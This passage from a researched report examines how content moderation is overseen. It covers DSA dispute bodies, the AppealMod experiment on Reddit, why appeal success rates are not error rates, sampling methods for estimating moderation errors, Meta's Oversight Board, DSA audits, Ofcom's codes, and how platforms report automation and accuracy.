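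A company could settle such disputes by recording who or what decided each appeal, how long the decision took, and whether the decision-maker opened the user's explanation. The Dutch case against X shows why these records matter, because the company failed to show meaningful human involvement. That case concerned privacy law and an initial restriction rather than an appeal, but a user who doubts that anyone read their complaint faces much the same problem of proof.

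### Dispute bodies outside the platform

Under Article 21 of the DSA, users can take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose experts are independent of the platform. Husovec calls this a system of second opinions because the bodies' decisions don't bind the platform. He argues that a company that writes its own rules can't interpret them impartially when the outcome affects its business.

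Users may go to an outside body without complaining to the platform first, and the DSA sets no deadline for doing so. They can choose any body with the right expertise. Husovec expects most bodies to charge fees, so users will probably try the free internal complaint before paying for an outside opinion. If they win before the outside body, the platform must reimburse them.

The payment is meant to encourage better moderation as well as compensate users. Platforms have tended to remove too much, because leaving a post up can be riskier for them than deleting it. Before the DSA, Husovec and Lenka Fiala proposed making platforms pay a small amount each time an outsider found a mistake, and tested the idea in an experiment. If enough users took part, the payments would add up and give the company a reason to improve its internal process.

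The financial pressure on a platform depends heavily on how many users bring cases. If each lost case cost it €100, a thousand would cost €100,000, which is negligible for a company of Meta's size, whereas a million would cost €100 million. A user who has had one comment removed has little reason to pay a fee and wait for an opinion that the platform can ignore, so the cases most likely to put pressure on a company are those about accounts and income.

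*Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, had found platform decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases by May 2026. The centre handles complaints about posts that platforms left up as well as posts they removed, and it described some of the problems as striking and recurrent. The figure doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong, because users choose which disputes to bring. It also doesn't show how many users got their posts or accounts back, because platforms can decline to follow the decisions.

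The number is also tiny compared with the volume of moderation. In the second half of 2025, eight large social media platforms filed about 630 million statements of reasons in the EU database. Outside bodies can show a company where its reasoning is poor, but they reach hardly any of the people affected by its decisions.

Two bodies could also reach opposite conclusions about the same post. Husovec thinks such conflicts should be easy to resolve, because the platform can follow whichever decision it finds more convincing. That is practical, but it gives the choice back to the platform, whose impartiality was in doubt.

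### What users want from an appeal

In a 2020 experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues asked people to write appeals in hypothetical cases. Many defended what they had done, added context or questioned the policy, and many explicitly asked for a human review. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), which summarises this research, adds that some people don't know what to write or what might persuade a moderator. A structured form can help by showing which facts matter. Users in another study described appealing as "speaking into a void".

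The 2020 experiment also compared several appeal processes and found no difference in how fair people thought they were. But the appeals could not change the outcome, and every participant ended up with an unwelcome decision. People might see a better process as fairer if it sometimes changed the decision. Atreja and colleagues point to evidence that the outcome affects people's satisfaction with a process. To separate the effects of process and outcome, researchers would have to compare people who won their appeals without any human contact with people who lost after a real conversation.

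In a 2021 study, Vaccaro and colleagues held nine online workshops with 33 people from three groups that had often had trouble with moderation (people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists). The participants discussed real cases, including that of Francie Latour, whose sons had been the target of a stranger's racist insult. She repeated the insult in a Facebook post, which Facebook deleted within 20 minutes, after only two friends had responded. The alternatives that participants designed centred on more representation, better communication and more compassion.

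The researchers recruited small groups of people for their experience and did not aim for a nationally representative sample. The workshops are therefore better evidence of what an appeal process might lack than of how many users would want each change. Their emphasis on communication does fit the earlier requests for human review.

This evidence that many users ask for a person challenges Griffin and Stallman's doubts about dignity. They could reply that users imagine a thoughtful reader rather than a contractor with forty seconds to decide. Both points could be right. If so, a platform that has a person glance at each appeal is not giving users the careful review they had in mind.

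### Appeals to volunteer moderators

On Reddit, the volunteer moderators who ban a user often hear the appeal as well. They can ban users from their own community, called a subreddit, and Reddit requires them to allow appeals against permanent bans. Moderators across the site banned over 4.9 million users in 2021. If 5% of those users had appealed, moderators would have had roughly 250,000 appeals to handle.

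Atreja and colleagues interviewed Reddit moderators and found that, unlike a company's appeal reviewer, they often consider more than whether a ban was a mistake. They do check for mistakes, and one admitted that a moderator might have missed a joke. But they also look at how the user behaves elsewhere on Reddit, ask why the user thinks the ban happened, and test whether the user understands the rules. They are more likely to reinstate someone who apologises.

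Many appeals to volunteer moderators focus on whether the user will behave better next time. This approach suits someone who lost their temper once and regrets it, but it is worse for someone who did nothing wrong, because denying the offence can look unrepentant. A successful appeal therefore does not necessarily show that the original ban was wrong.

Appeals can take moderators a lot of work. Even when a user sends only one angry sentence, the moderator has to read their history, ask questions and sometimes put up with abuse. Moderators still wanted to talk to users directly and make every decision themselves. They worried that software would reject a genuine question about a slur because it contained the slur, or that users would learn which answers got them past it.

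Atreja and colleagues built AppealMod, a tool that leaves appeal decisions to moderators but requires more effort from users. When a banned user appeals, a bot sends them a form with questions about what happened and the community's rules. Moderators don't see the appeal until the user completes the form, which took a median of just under five minutes.

The researchers tested the tool for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. They randomly assigned 880 appealing users to the ordinary process or to AppealMod:

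| | Ordinary process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that received a reply | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form removed 70% of the appeals and most of the abuse from the moderators' queue. People were more likely to complete the form if their first message resembled past successful appeals. This suggests that the form mainly discouraged users who had little chance of success, although the comparison depends on moderators' past decisions and may miss good appeals of the kind they used to reject.

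The number of successful appeals was similar in both groups, with no statistically significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop with AppealMod. Only 11% succeeded under the ordinary process, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.5 percentage points fewer successes with AppealMod to 2.6 points more. Some people who abandoned the form may have deserved to return to the community, and they could easily include users with poor English or little confidence.

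Moderators replied to 80% of the appeals they saw from users who finished the form, compared with 60% under the ordinary process. However, only 24% of all users who appealed in the AppealMod group received a reply from a moderator.

### Why reversal rates are not error rates

The r/pics experiment also shows that the success rate of appeals can be misleading. Moderators granted 11% of the appeals they saw under the ordinary process and 32% with AppealMod, but the number of successful appeals hardly changed. The rate rose because moderators saw far fewer appeals.

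Neither the success rate of appeals nor the share of removals reversed on appeal shows how many removals were wrong. If a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 8,000, then 40% of appeals succeed and 0.8% of all removals are reversed. A critic might quote the 40% as proof of terrible moderation, and the company might quote the 0.8% as proof that its moderation is nearly perfect.

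The missing number is the total of wrongful removals, including those that nobody appealed. The same published figures are compatible with very different totals, even if every reversal was correct:

| Wrongful removals | Share of all removals that were wrong | Share of the mistakes that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 80% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 16% |
| 200,000 | 20% | 4% |

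If 50,000 removals were wrong, 42,000 of them were still in place after the appeals. Some users probably never noticed the removal, didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble, or expected to lose. Others may have appealed to a reviewer who made the same mistake.

Reviewers can also restore posts that do break the rules. Suppose that 10,000 of the 20,000 appeals concerned wrongful removals, and that reviewers reversed 7,500 of these and 500 correct removals. The success rate would still be 40%, but reviewers would have corrected only 15% of the 50,000 mistakes and made 500 new ones.

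A falling success rate for appeals is hard to interpret. The platform may have become more accurate and left users with fewer good grounds to appeal, or the reviewers who decide appeals may have become stricter. A new button that makes appealing easier could also bring in more hopeless cases. To estimate the error rate, the platform has to check a random sample of all its removals.

The DSA requires platforms to publish figures on complaints, and since the second half of 2025 they have had to use a common template. The template should make comparisons easier, but Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found problems in the reports of all eight platforms they examined. They advise caution about comparisons based on these data without further checks.

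The new reports divide appeals by outcome, including whether the platform upheld its original decision, reversed it or never decided the appeal, for instance because the user withdrew. Counting undecided appeals lowers the success rate. If 4,000 of the 20,000 appeals in the example ended without a decision, the success rate would be 40% of all appeals but 50% of decided ones. Pinterest was the only platform to report partial reversals, which made up 0.5% of its outcomes. A partial reversal might mean restoring a user's account while leaving the offending post down.

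The number of moderation actions is also uncertain, which makes the share reversed on appeal uncertain. For actions that LinkedIn took on its own initiative under its terms, Trujillo and colleagues counted about 150,000 in the EU database and 4 million in the company's report. The same number of reversals would therefore give a rate about 27 times as high using the first total as using the second. For YouTube's actions on user content, excluding advertisements, the two totals differed by a factor of more than 170.

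Platforms' own accuracy figures suggest how many mistakes appeals might have to correct. Facebook reported 96% precision for its automated moderation, and about 172 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms in the second half of 2025. If that precision held for all those actions, about 6.9 million were mistaken. The estimate is rough because the precision figure comes from Facebook itself and some of the actions may have involved people. Even if the true number were a tenth as large, users would have had good reason to appeal hundreds of thousands of actions in those six months.

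## Oversight of the system as a whole

Overseeing a moderation system means taking responsibility for how often its decisions are wrong, on which subjects and for which users. An appeal reviewer can correct a hundred removals without learning any of this, because the users who appeal are not a random sample.

An overseer may be able to measure how well the system works, find out why it fails, order a change, or stop all or part of it, but many overseers have only some of these powers. Measuring a problem also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. For example, almost everyone who appealed the removal of the Colombian police cartoon won, but Meta left the image on its matching list until the Oversight Board took up the case.

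### Estimating errors from a sample

To find out how often its removals are wrong, a service can pick some at random and have expert reviewers decide each one again, ideally without seeing the original decision. For an error rate p and a margin of error d, the number of decisions they need at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For an error rate of about 5% and a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 decisions. This number is nearly the same whether the service removed one million posts or one hundred million. At ten minutes per decision, one expert would need about 300 hours to review the sample.

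Halving the margin of error quadruples the sample, to about 7,300 decisions. Separate figures for different groups require a sample for each group, so a service that wants the original margin for each of five rules in each of twenty languages needs 100 samples, or about 182,500 decisions. It will probably accept a wider margin in the smaller languages, where expert reviewers are hardest to find.

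Missed violations are harder to measure. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, 1,825 random posts contain about two violations, far too few to show what share the system misses. If it misses half, the experts need about 97 violations to estimate that share even to within ten percentage points, and would have to read roughly 97,000 random posts to find them.

A service can reduce the work by reading more of the posts that a classifier scores highly, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Dobi and colleagues use a model to help choose samples at Pinterest. As an invented example, suppose a million posts include 1,000 violations, 600 of them among the 10,000 posts with the highest scores. Experts who read 1,000 of those 10,000 will find about 60 violations. Each post they read represents ten, so they correctly estimate that the high-scoring group contains about 600.

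The other 400 violations, which the classifier fails to recognise, are the hardest to count because they are scattered among 990,000 low-scoring posts. If the experts read 1,000 of these posts, each one represents 990. About two times in three, they will find no violations and estimate that there are none. If they find one, they will estimate 990.

### When the experts disagree or a model replaces them

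These calculations treat the experts' answers as correct. Suppose that the system is wrong on 5% of decisions and the experts on 3%, and that their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question, the experts will then disagree with the system on

0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.7%

of decisions. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only measures the wrong figure more precisely. If the service knows the experts' error rate a, it can recover the true rate from the measured rate m as (m − a)/(1 − 2a), which here gives 5%. But it can learn a only by having someone examine a set of cases more carefully than the experts did.

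Sometimes a rule is so ambiguous that more careful review will not settle whether a removal was wrong, and the service can then report a range of error rates. For example, if three experts re-examine 1,825 removals, all three might call 60 wrong, and two of the three might call another 40 wrong. The error rate is 3.3% if the experts must be unanimous and 5.5% if a majority is enough. Reporting both figures shows how much of the apparent error comes from disagreement about the rule.

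If a model measures the error rate instead of experts, it may share the system's mistakes. Suppose the system is wrong on 5% of decisions, and the measuring model makes the same mistake on three-fifths of those but is otherwise always right. The measured error rate will be 2%. Shared mistakes are most likely when a company uses similar models to enforce its rules and to check the enforcement, or trains both on the same labels.

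Once Meta publishes prevalence figures measured with AI, a change in these figures could come from the content, the enforcement or the new labelling method, much as new reviewer training affected Instagram's nudity figures. To separate these causes, the company could have people and the AI label the same samples for a few months and publish both sets of results.

### Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

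A reference set is a fixed collection of posts that experts have labelled. Because the posts don't change, a service can use them to compare two models, or the same model in March and in June. However, the set becomes outdated as users invent new slang and rule-writers add exceptions. If the posts end up in a model's training data, the model may score well because it has learned the answers. Services therefore also need fresh random samples of posts.

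Fresh samples help detect drift, a change in performance over time. Drift can be gradual, but a faulty update can also change performance suddenly. Meta reports that a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period". If the number had doubled for three days of a 92-day quarter, the quarter's total would have risen by only about 3%, and an overseer who looked at quarterly error rates would probably miss it. Daily counts of removals and appeals are cruder, but they can reveal a fault in time to switch back to the previous version.

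Before launch, Meta compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Meta says it deploys a system only after the system has consistently outperformed existing methods, and that it continues to track accuracy afterwards. In early tests, one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught.

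These are Meta's own claims, and it doesn't give sample sizes or error rates. A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. Meta also says that user reports of high-profile impersonation fell by 80%, which is encouraging, although reports can fall for other reasons.

An average improvement can also hide a loss for a smaller group. Suppose that a test contains 9,900 posts in English and 100 in Amharic:

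| | English correct | Amharic correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 98% | 70% | 97.7% |
| New system | 98.5% | 50% | 98.0% |

A new moderation system can pass a test of overall accuracy even if it does no better than chance in Amharic. A company can prevent this by setting a minimum accuracy for each language, but it needs enough test posts in each language to measure accuracy reliably.

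Meta's own staff can measure errors, find their causes, change the models and switch them off, but they answer to managers who want the new systems to succeed. Meta describes its rollout as phased and careful, while some employees have warned that it is too fast, The Decoder reported. In its account of the testing, Meta does not name anyone who could halt the rollout against those managers' wishes.

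### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has 20 expert members, according to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Users can bring it cases, and Meta can refer them, as it did with the Pakistani speech. The Board takes only the cases it expects to have the biggest lasting impact, according to an article excerpted by The Living Library. A handful of cases chosen this way can't show how often Meta is wrong, but a well-chosen case can expose a fault that affects many posts.

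In an early case, a classifier removed an Instagram post for a breast cancer campaign in Brazil as nudity. Meta's rules allowed such images for health education, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), the Board then advised Meta to improve its detection of text in images, and in July 2021 Meta introduced better recognition of signs that a post concerned breast cancer. Over 30 days in early 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed automatically.

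This is good evidence that Meta changed the system, and it gives a rough measure of the effect. It doesn't show how many of the 2,500 posts the reviewers left up. That total is also small for Instagram, though one of those posts may matter a great deal to someone who has just found a lump.

In other cases, the Board found the cause by asking why Meta had treated similar posts differently. Users had posted AI-made nude images resembling two public figures, one American and one Indian. Meta had put the American image on a matching list but not the Indian one. It told the Board that it had relied on media reports to list the American image, and the media had not covered the Indian case. This method leaves most private victims unprotected, since the media don't report on them. Someone reviewing only the American image would have had no reason to notice the problem.

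The Board also found a problem with thresholds. Early in the Israel-Hamas war in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the scores at which classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza for violence, hate speech, incitement or bullying. This gave more weight to avoiding missed violations, relative to avoiding wrongful removals, than before. According to the Board, Meta missed fewer violations but also removed many harmless posts. Software removed a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and rejected the user's appeal, without human review of either decision.

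The Board overturned the removal of the video. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but Meta only has to respond to its recommendations about thresholds, rules or software. The Board could therefore restore the video but could not raise the threshold for everyone else. It also cannot stop a classifier, and it depends on Meta for most of its information about how the systems work.

Meta follows much of the Oversight Board's advice anyway. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. Meta says it has committed to implementing 80% of 326 recommendations or to exploring whether it can. Meta's figure includes recommendations it may eventually reject, so the two are hard to compare. Neither figure distinguishes a minor change of wording from a change that affects millions of posts.

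Some of the changes that followed reached many users. By February 2024, Meta had followed the Board's suggestion to let users who appealed a hate speech removal explain that their post was, for example, a joke or meant to raise awareness. Meta received more than seven million such appeals that month, and eight in ten of the users added context. After another recommendation, Meta began warning users about posts that might break a rule, so that they could edit them. More than 100 million posts triggered these warnings in 12 weeks of 2023. These figures don't show whether Meta made fewer mistakes as a result.

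Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that Meta, following the Board's guidance, improved its notices to users whose posts it removes after a government complaint. Over a year, its rate of notifying users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. The Board has also begun its first review of how Meta disables accounts, a subject on which cases about single posts had given it little say.

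In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect that Meta's 2026 plan for AI enforcement would bring fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less distressing work for reviewers. But they wanted regular audits of how the models perform in practice, and asked Meta to publish its test results, including those for different cultures and conflict zones. They also offered to assess the systems independently. Results for each language would reveal the problem in the Amharic example, which an overall accuracy figure hides, but for now Meta decides whether to publish them.

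### Risk assessments and audits in the EU

Articles 34 to 37 of the DSA apply to the largest platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires them to regularly assess the risks their services pose to society, including risks from their moderation systems, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Article 36 allows the European Commission to demand further measures in a crisis. Article 37 requires the companies to have an independent auditor check at least once a year whether they have met their duties.

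Platforms write their own risk assessments. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, a report on the first of these assessments found serious risks but judged the platforms' countermeasures effective. The countermeasures included automated detection and improvements to human and automated moderation. That conclusion depends on the evidence behind it, and a platform can truthfully list a new classifier as a safeguard without disclosing how many lawful posts it removes.

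Audits add an outside check. Auditors give an opinion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* compares the first two years:

| Opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Few opinions were negative in the second year, but 19 platforms received at least one negative opinion, according to Compact. Only Stripchat, a pornography service, received a fully positive result. According to the accounting firm KPMG, moderation duties drew the most negative opinions that year, especially those to handle complaints, work with trusted flaggers and prevent misuse.

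The audit opinions reveal little about how accurate automated moderation is. A platform can run a complaint system that meets the legal requirements while its classifier makes many mistakes. Platforms may also set part of the standard they are audited against. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that some of the reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined. If a platform defines prompt complaint handling as within 30 days, an auditor who applies that definition will pass a service that takes 29 days.

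When an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, but the platform can refuse them. The accounting firm EY finished its second audits in August 2025. Google then published a report on what it would do in response, so the public can at least judge its reasons for rejecting some recommendations.

A platform can also change auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other auditors and gave unfavourable opinions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), X hired another firm, BDO, instead of working to implement FTI's recommendations. Companies change auditors for many reasons, but an auditor who expects to be replaced after a critical report has a financial reason to be lenient. A regulator that assigned auditors to platforms could remove much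 of that incentive.

The Commission can order changes. By KPMG's count, it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. Meta later committed to letting users explain their appeals, which shows how an investigation can change a system for ordinary users.

Outsiders can also compare what a platform publishes in different places. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks, one of which recalculates the totals in a platform's transparency report from the platform's entries in the EU database. Both sets of figures come from the platform, so a match shows that they are consistent but not that they are accurate.

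The other check compares the database with the platform's own data, which regulators and approved researchers can request under Article 40. A researcher would collect the posts the platform had moderated, use AI to classify the violations, reconstruct the statements of reasons and compare them with those the platform filed. This could reveal unreported removals and misleading explanations. But it starts from posts the platform acted on, so it would not find violations the platform missed. The researcher's AI will also make mistakes, and someone has to decide whether each mismatch is the platform's fault.

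### Ofcom's codes in the UK

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. It publishes codes of practice that recommend ways to comply with the law. Services may use other methods, but they must then show that these meet the same duties (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines*).

Ofcom's *Summary of our decisions* recommends that every service covered by the code have a moderation function that can assess suspected illegal content and take it down swiftly. Large services, and smaller ones with several kinds of risk, should also have internal content policies and performance targets for moderation. A service can be held to its targets, but a target for speed alone would encourage hasty removals.

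Other recommendations cover what services should use software to detect. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use technology to detect images of child sexual abuse that nobody has identified before. It also extends matching against lists of known images to more services, including pornography sites, and recommends matching for terrorist material. The government laid the new codes before Parliament the same day (Murray, 2026, in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*), and they should take effect in early 2027.

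The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* points out that matching lets a service remove a known image without anyone looking at it again. This spares reviewers, but it makes the accuracy of the list of known images more important. Detecting unknown images is harder because nobody has reviewed them, and a classifier can mistake innocent family photographs for abuse.

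In *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, the internet lawyer Graham Smith (2025) raised broader objections to Ofcom's 2025 proposals for more detection technology. He argued that software can analyse only the post and perhaps some other data from the platform, while guilt often depends on facts elsewhere. A message about an investment may be fraud or an honest offer, depending on whether the investment exists. He also thought the proposals were too vague for users to reasonably predict which posts the tools would block, because Ofcom wanted platforms to judge for themselves whether a suitable tool existed and how to balance wrongful removals against missed violations.

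Ofcom postponed the broadest of these measures and plans to consult again in spring 2027. It is now considering whether to tell certain services which technologies to use. This could partly answer the complaint about vagueness, especially if Ofcom also set a standard of accuracy. It would not address the missing context, which is a much smaller problem for known abuse images than for fraud.

In a November release, Ofcom (2026) said that, after it contacted them, several services, including the pornography site xHamster, had begun matching uploads against known intimate images shared without consent. It had also opened two investigations into other services and was writing to more than 1,000 services. Ofcom gave no figures on how many images the matching had stopped or how many it had blocked by mistake.

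Ofcom can investigate and fine services. By December 2025 it had opened investigations into 92 services and issued three fines, according to MLex's *Tech platforms' online safety risk mitigation examined in UK watchdog's report* (2025). It can also issue a Technology Notice requiring a service to deal with terrorist or child abuse material. But Ofcom explains that the government must first approve minimum standards of accuracy, and someone must accredit tools that meet them. Ofcom sent its final advice on these standards in May 2026. One benefit of the delay is that somebody must test a tool before Ofcom can impose it.

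*Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) describes supporters who call the Act's enforcement too timid and critics who expect the Act to cause over-removal. Ofcom replies that it must consult, gather evidence and respect human rights law before it acts. A regulator that measured both wrongful removals and failures to remove harmful content could show which complaint is better founded.

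The main overseers differ in what they can do:

| Overseer | Measure | Find causes | Order a change | Stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own staff | Yes | Yes | With management's support | With management's support |
| Oversight Board | Mostly through information from Meta | Yes, by questioning Meta | Only for the post in the case | No |
| DSA auditor | Yes, for compliance with legal duties | Partly | No, only recommends | No |
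| European Commission | Yes, by demanding information | Yes | Yes | Can impose interim measures in urgent cases |
| Ofcom | Yes, by demanding information | Yes | Yes, after finding a breach | Can ask a court to restrict a service |

Outside bodies with strong powers tend to act late, and their strongest powers are imprecise. A court order restricting a whole service, for example, affects far more than a faulty classifier. In practice, only the company can switch off the classifier within an hour.

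### Can checking the system replace checking individual cases?

Under Griffin and Stallman's reading of the DSA, most human effort would go into improving the system rather than deciding each complaint. The case for this is strong when many errors have the same cause. The change to how Instagram handles breast cancer posts affected 2,500 posts in a month, while a successful appeal would have restored one. Only someone who looks across many decisions can discover that a classifier performs worse in Amharic than in English.

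However, random samples can easily miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose a classifier mistakes one harmless religious symbol for an extremist one, and this error causes one in 10,000 removals. A sample of 1,825 removals has about a 17% chance of including at least one such case. If the service removes ten million posts, 1,000 people lose a post because of the fault. A few of them will probably appeal, and a reviewer who reads their explanations could recognise the problem long before an auditor does.

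Individual cases are one way overseers learn about the system. In its draft duties for the largest services, Ofcom has proposed that platforms examine their appeals data for signs that they treat political viewpoints differently. This could reveal a real bias, but success rates also depend on which removals users appeal. If a party urges its supporters to appeal every removal, many will appeal correct ones, and their success rate will fall even if the platform treats everyone alike. Reviewing a random sample of removals from each side would be a fairer test, although the platform would then have to infer its users' politics.

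Correcting the system also does nothing for the people it has already harmed unless the company finds and reverses the old decisions. Meta did this for the Colombian cartoon after taking the image off its list. This was possible because every removal had the same identifiable cause and Meta could find the copies. A company can't reverse a thousand unrelated misjudgements by tired reviewers this way, because someone has to examine each one separately. Even a complete reversal may come too late for a video of a war, which people needed to see at the time.

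## How much people do at each point

Companies often describe how automated their moderation is with a single percentage, but a service has several such percentages, and they can differ widely. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 flagged items in a month. Users flag 100,000 of them and software flags the rest. A classifier settles 900,000 of the items by itself. The other 100,000 are unclear, so an LLM moderator reviews half of them and people review the other half. Users then appeal 20,000 decisions, and people decide 18,000 of those appeals.

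At 40 seconds per review and five minutes per appeal, people spend about 2,060 hours on individual cases. Suppose staff spend another 2,000 hours writing rules, labelling examples and checking results.

| What the percentage counts | People's share |
|---|---|
| Detections | 10% |
| First decisions | 5% |
| Reviews of unclear items | 50% |
| Appeals | 90% |
| Staff time spent on individual cases | 51% |

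This company could truthfully tell investors that software makes 95% of its decisions and tell users that people handle nine in ten appeals. If the LLM took over another 40,000 reviews, people's share of first decisions would fall by only four percentage points, from 5% to 1%, but the reviewers would lose four-fifths of their work.

### What the EU database records

The largest public source on automation is the EU's database of statements of reasons. Each statement has one field for whether the platform used automated means to detect the item (yes or no) and another for whether its decision was fully, partially or not automated.

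The two fields can have opposite values. If a user reports a post and an LLM removes it, the detection is not automated but the decision is fully automated. If a classifier sends a post to a reviewer who decides alone, the detection is automated but the decision is not.

"Partially automated" is the hardest value to interpret. It could describe a reviewer who reads each post alongside a classifier's score, or one who approves several hundred removals with a single click. It could also describe software that applies a person's earlier decision to another copy of the same picture. Trujillo and colleagues found signs that platforms interpret the terms differently, and they want the European Commission to define them more explicitly.

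The database also misses much of what reviewers do, because platforms file a statement only when they restrict something. If a reviewer reads ten posts and removes two, the other eight don't appear. A service whose reviewers mostly clear harmless posts will therefore look more automated than it is.

### What the platforms report

The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined filed some 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, with TikTok and Pinterest filing about 169 million each. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. People may have taken part in the other 9%, which is about 15 million decisions, or 83,000 a day, so even a highly automated service can need a large staff.

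Pinterest marked no decisions as fully automated. In 99% of its statements, it reported that detection was not automated and that the decision was partially automated. If these statements were accurate, people at Pinterest would have found nearly all of those 169 million items. But in its transparency report for the same six months, Pinterest described very high levels of solely automated moderation.

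One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that a person judges an image once and software then removes every copy. Pinterest could describe those removals as partly human, because a person made the original judgement, or as automated, because nobody looked at the copies. If one judgement removed 10,000 copies, Pinterest could count either one human decision or 10,000. The explanation would also fit the finding that half of Pinterest's decisions concerned items more than 372 days old.

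Facebook and Instagram show a similar conflict. Their transparency reports described extensive automated moderation, but they marked no statements in the database as fully automated. For Facebook, the conflict may be mostly about the word "fully". When Trujillo and colleagues counted partially and fully automated decisions together, Facebook's two sources roughly agreed on what share of the actions it took on its own initiative under its terms were automated. The gap for Instagram was somewhat larger.

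X reported almost no automation in the database, but it also reported acting on practically every item on the day the user posted it, which the researchers consider implausible without automation. X's statements, about 220,000 in total, cover only illegal content. Its transparency report lists nearly 21 million other actions that X took on its own initiative under its terms, and none of these appear in the database. The database therefore can't show how much X's reviewers do.

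Flaggers' formal notices of illegal content led to about 0.1% of Facebook's statements and 0.04% of TikTok's. Seven of the eight platforms reported taking about 3,500 actions in total over six months in response to notices from trusted flaggers. These counts probably leave out many reports that users made under a platform's own rules, so the full share of detections that began with a person is unknown.

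### Accuracy and staffing by language

A low human share may mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking it. The DSA requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated tools for each official EU language, which should help to tell these apart. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures:

| Platform | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
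| Facebook | 96% | 52% | All 24 official EU languages |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | All 24 official EU languages |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | Unclear: the study describes it both by language and by country |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | None |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | By country |
| TikTok | 98% | 94% | By country |
| X | 99.8% | 99% | 7 languages |
| YouTube, user content | 86% | 0.15% | By country |
| YouTube, advertisements | 96% | 99.96% | By country |

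The platforms calculated these figures themselves. Facebook's recall of 52% would mean that its software misses almost as many violations as it finds. Users or reviewers would have to find the rest, and some would go unnoticed. X's figure of 99% is surprisingly high, given that Tonneau and colleagues found 80% of hateful tweets still online after five months, though their data came from 2022.

YouTube's recall for user content, 0.15%, is so low that it probably measures something other than the share of violations found. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on user content that it took on its own initiative under its terms. If software had taken all of them with 86% precision and found 0.15% of violations, users in the EU would have posted about 17 billion violations in six months. The researchers doubt that the platforms' figures are comparable.

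A breakdown by country is a poor substitute for one by language. A figure for Belgium, for example, would combine posts in Dutch, French and German, and could hide a classifier's poor performance in one of those languages. Snapchat says it generally doesn't track the language of its content.

Staffing figures have similar problems. They can count a moderator who speaks three languages three times. Meta reports that all its moderators are proficient in English and that 4% work only in English. Some of those who work in Spanish or Portuguese also handle posts from outside the EU, so they spend only part of their time on EU posts. X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without assigning them a language, and did not explain why.

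Even a correct headcount of reviewers for a language would not show how many posts each person reads or how many posts in that language need review. To compare coverage of Dutch and Estonian, a regulator would need the hours worked in each language and the number of flagged items waiting.

### Delay as a sign of human work

Outsiders can check some claims about automation by timing the decisions. Bluesky publishes the labels that its moderation service attaches to posts, such as "rude", which by default hides a post from users' feeds. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* covers 10.7 million of these labels from 2025. The researchers assumed that labels appearing in large numbers within seconds came from software, and that a delay of hours or days suggests a person was involved.

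| Label | Posts | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 7,361,000 | 5.5 seconds |
| Sexual content | 2,244,000 | 6.2 seconds |
| Nudity | 271,000 | 8.1 seconds |
| Removal from the service | 214,000 | 8.5 hours |
| Rudeness | 220,000 | 8.4 days |
| Threats | 12,000 | 10.8 days |
| Intolerance | 38,000 | 13.0 days |

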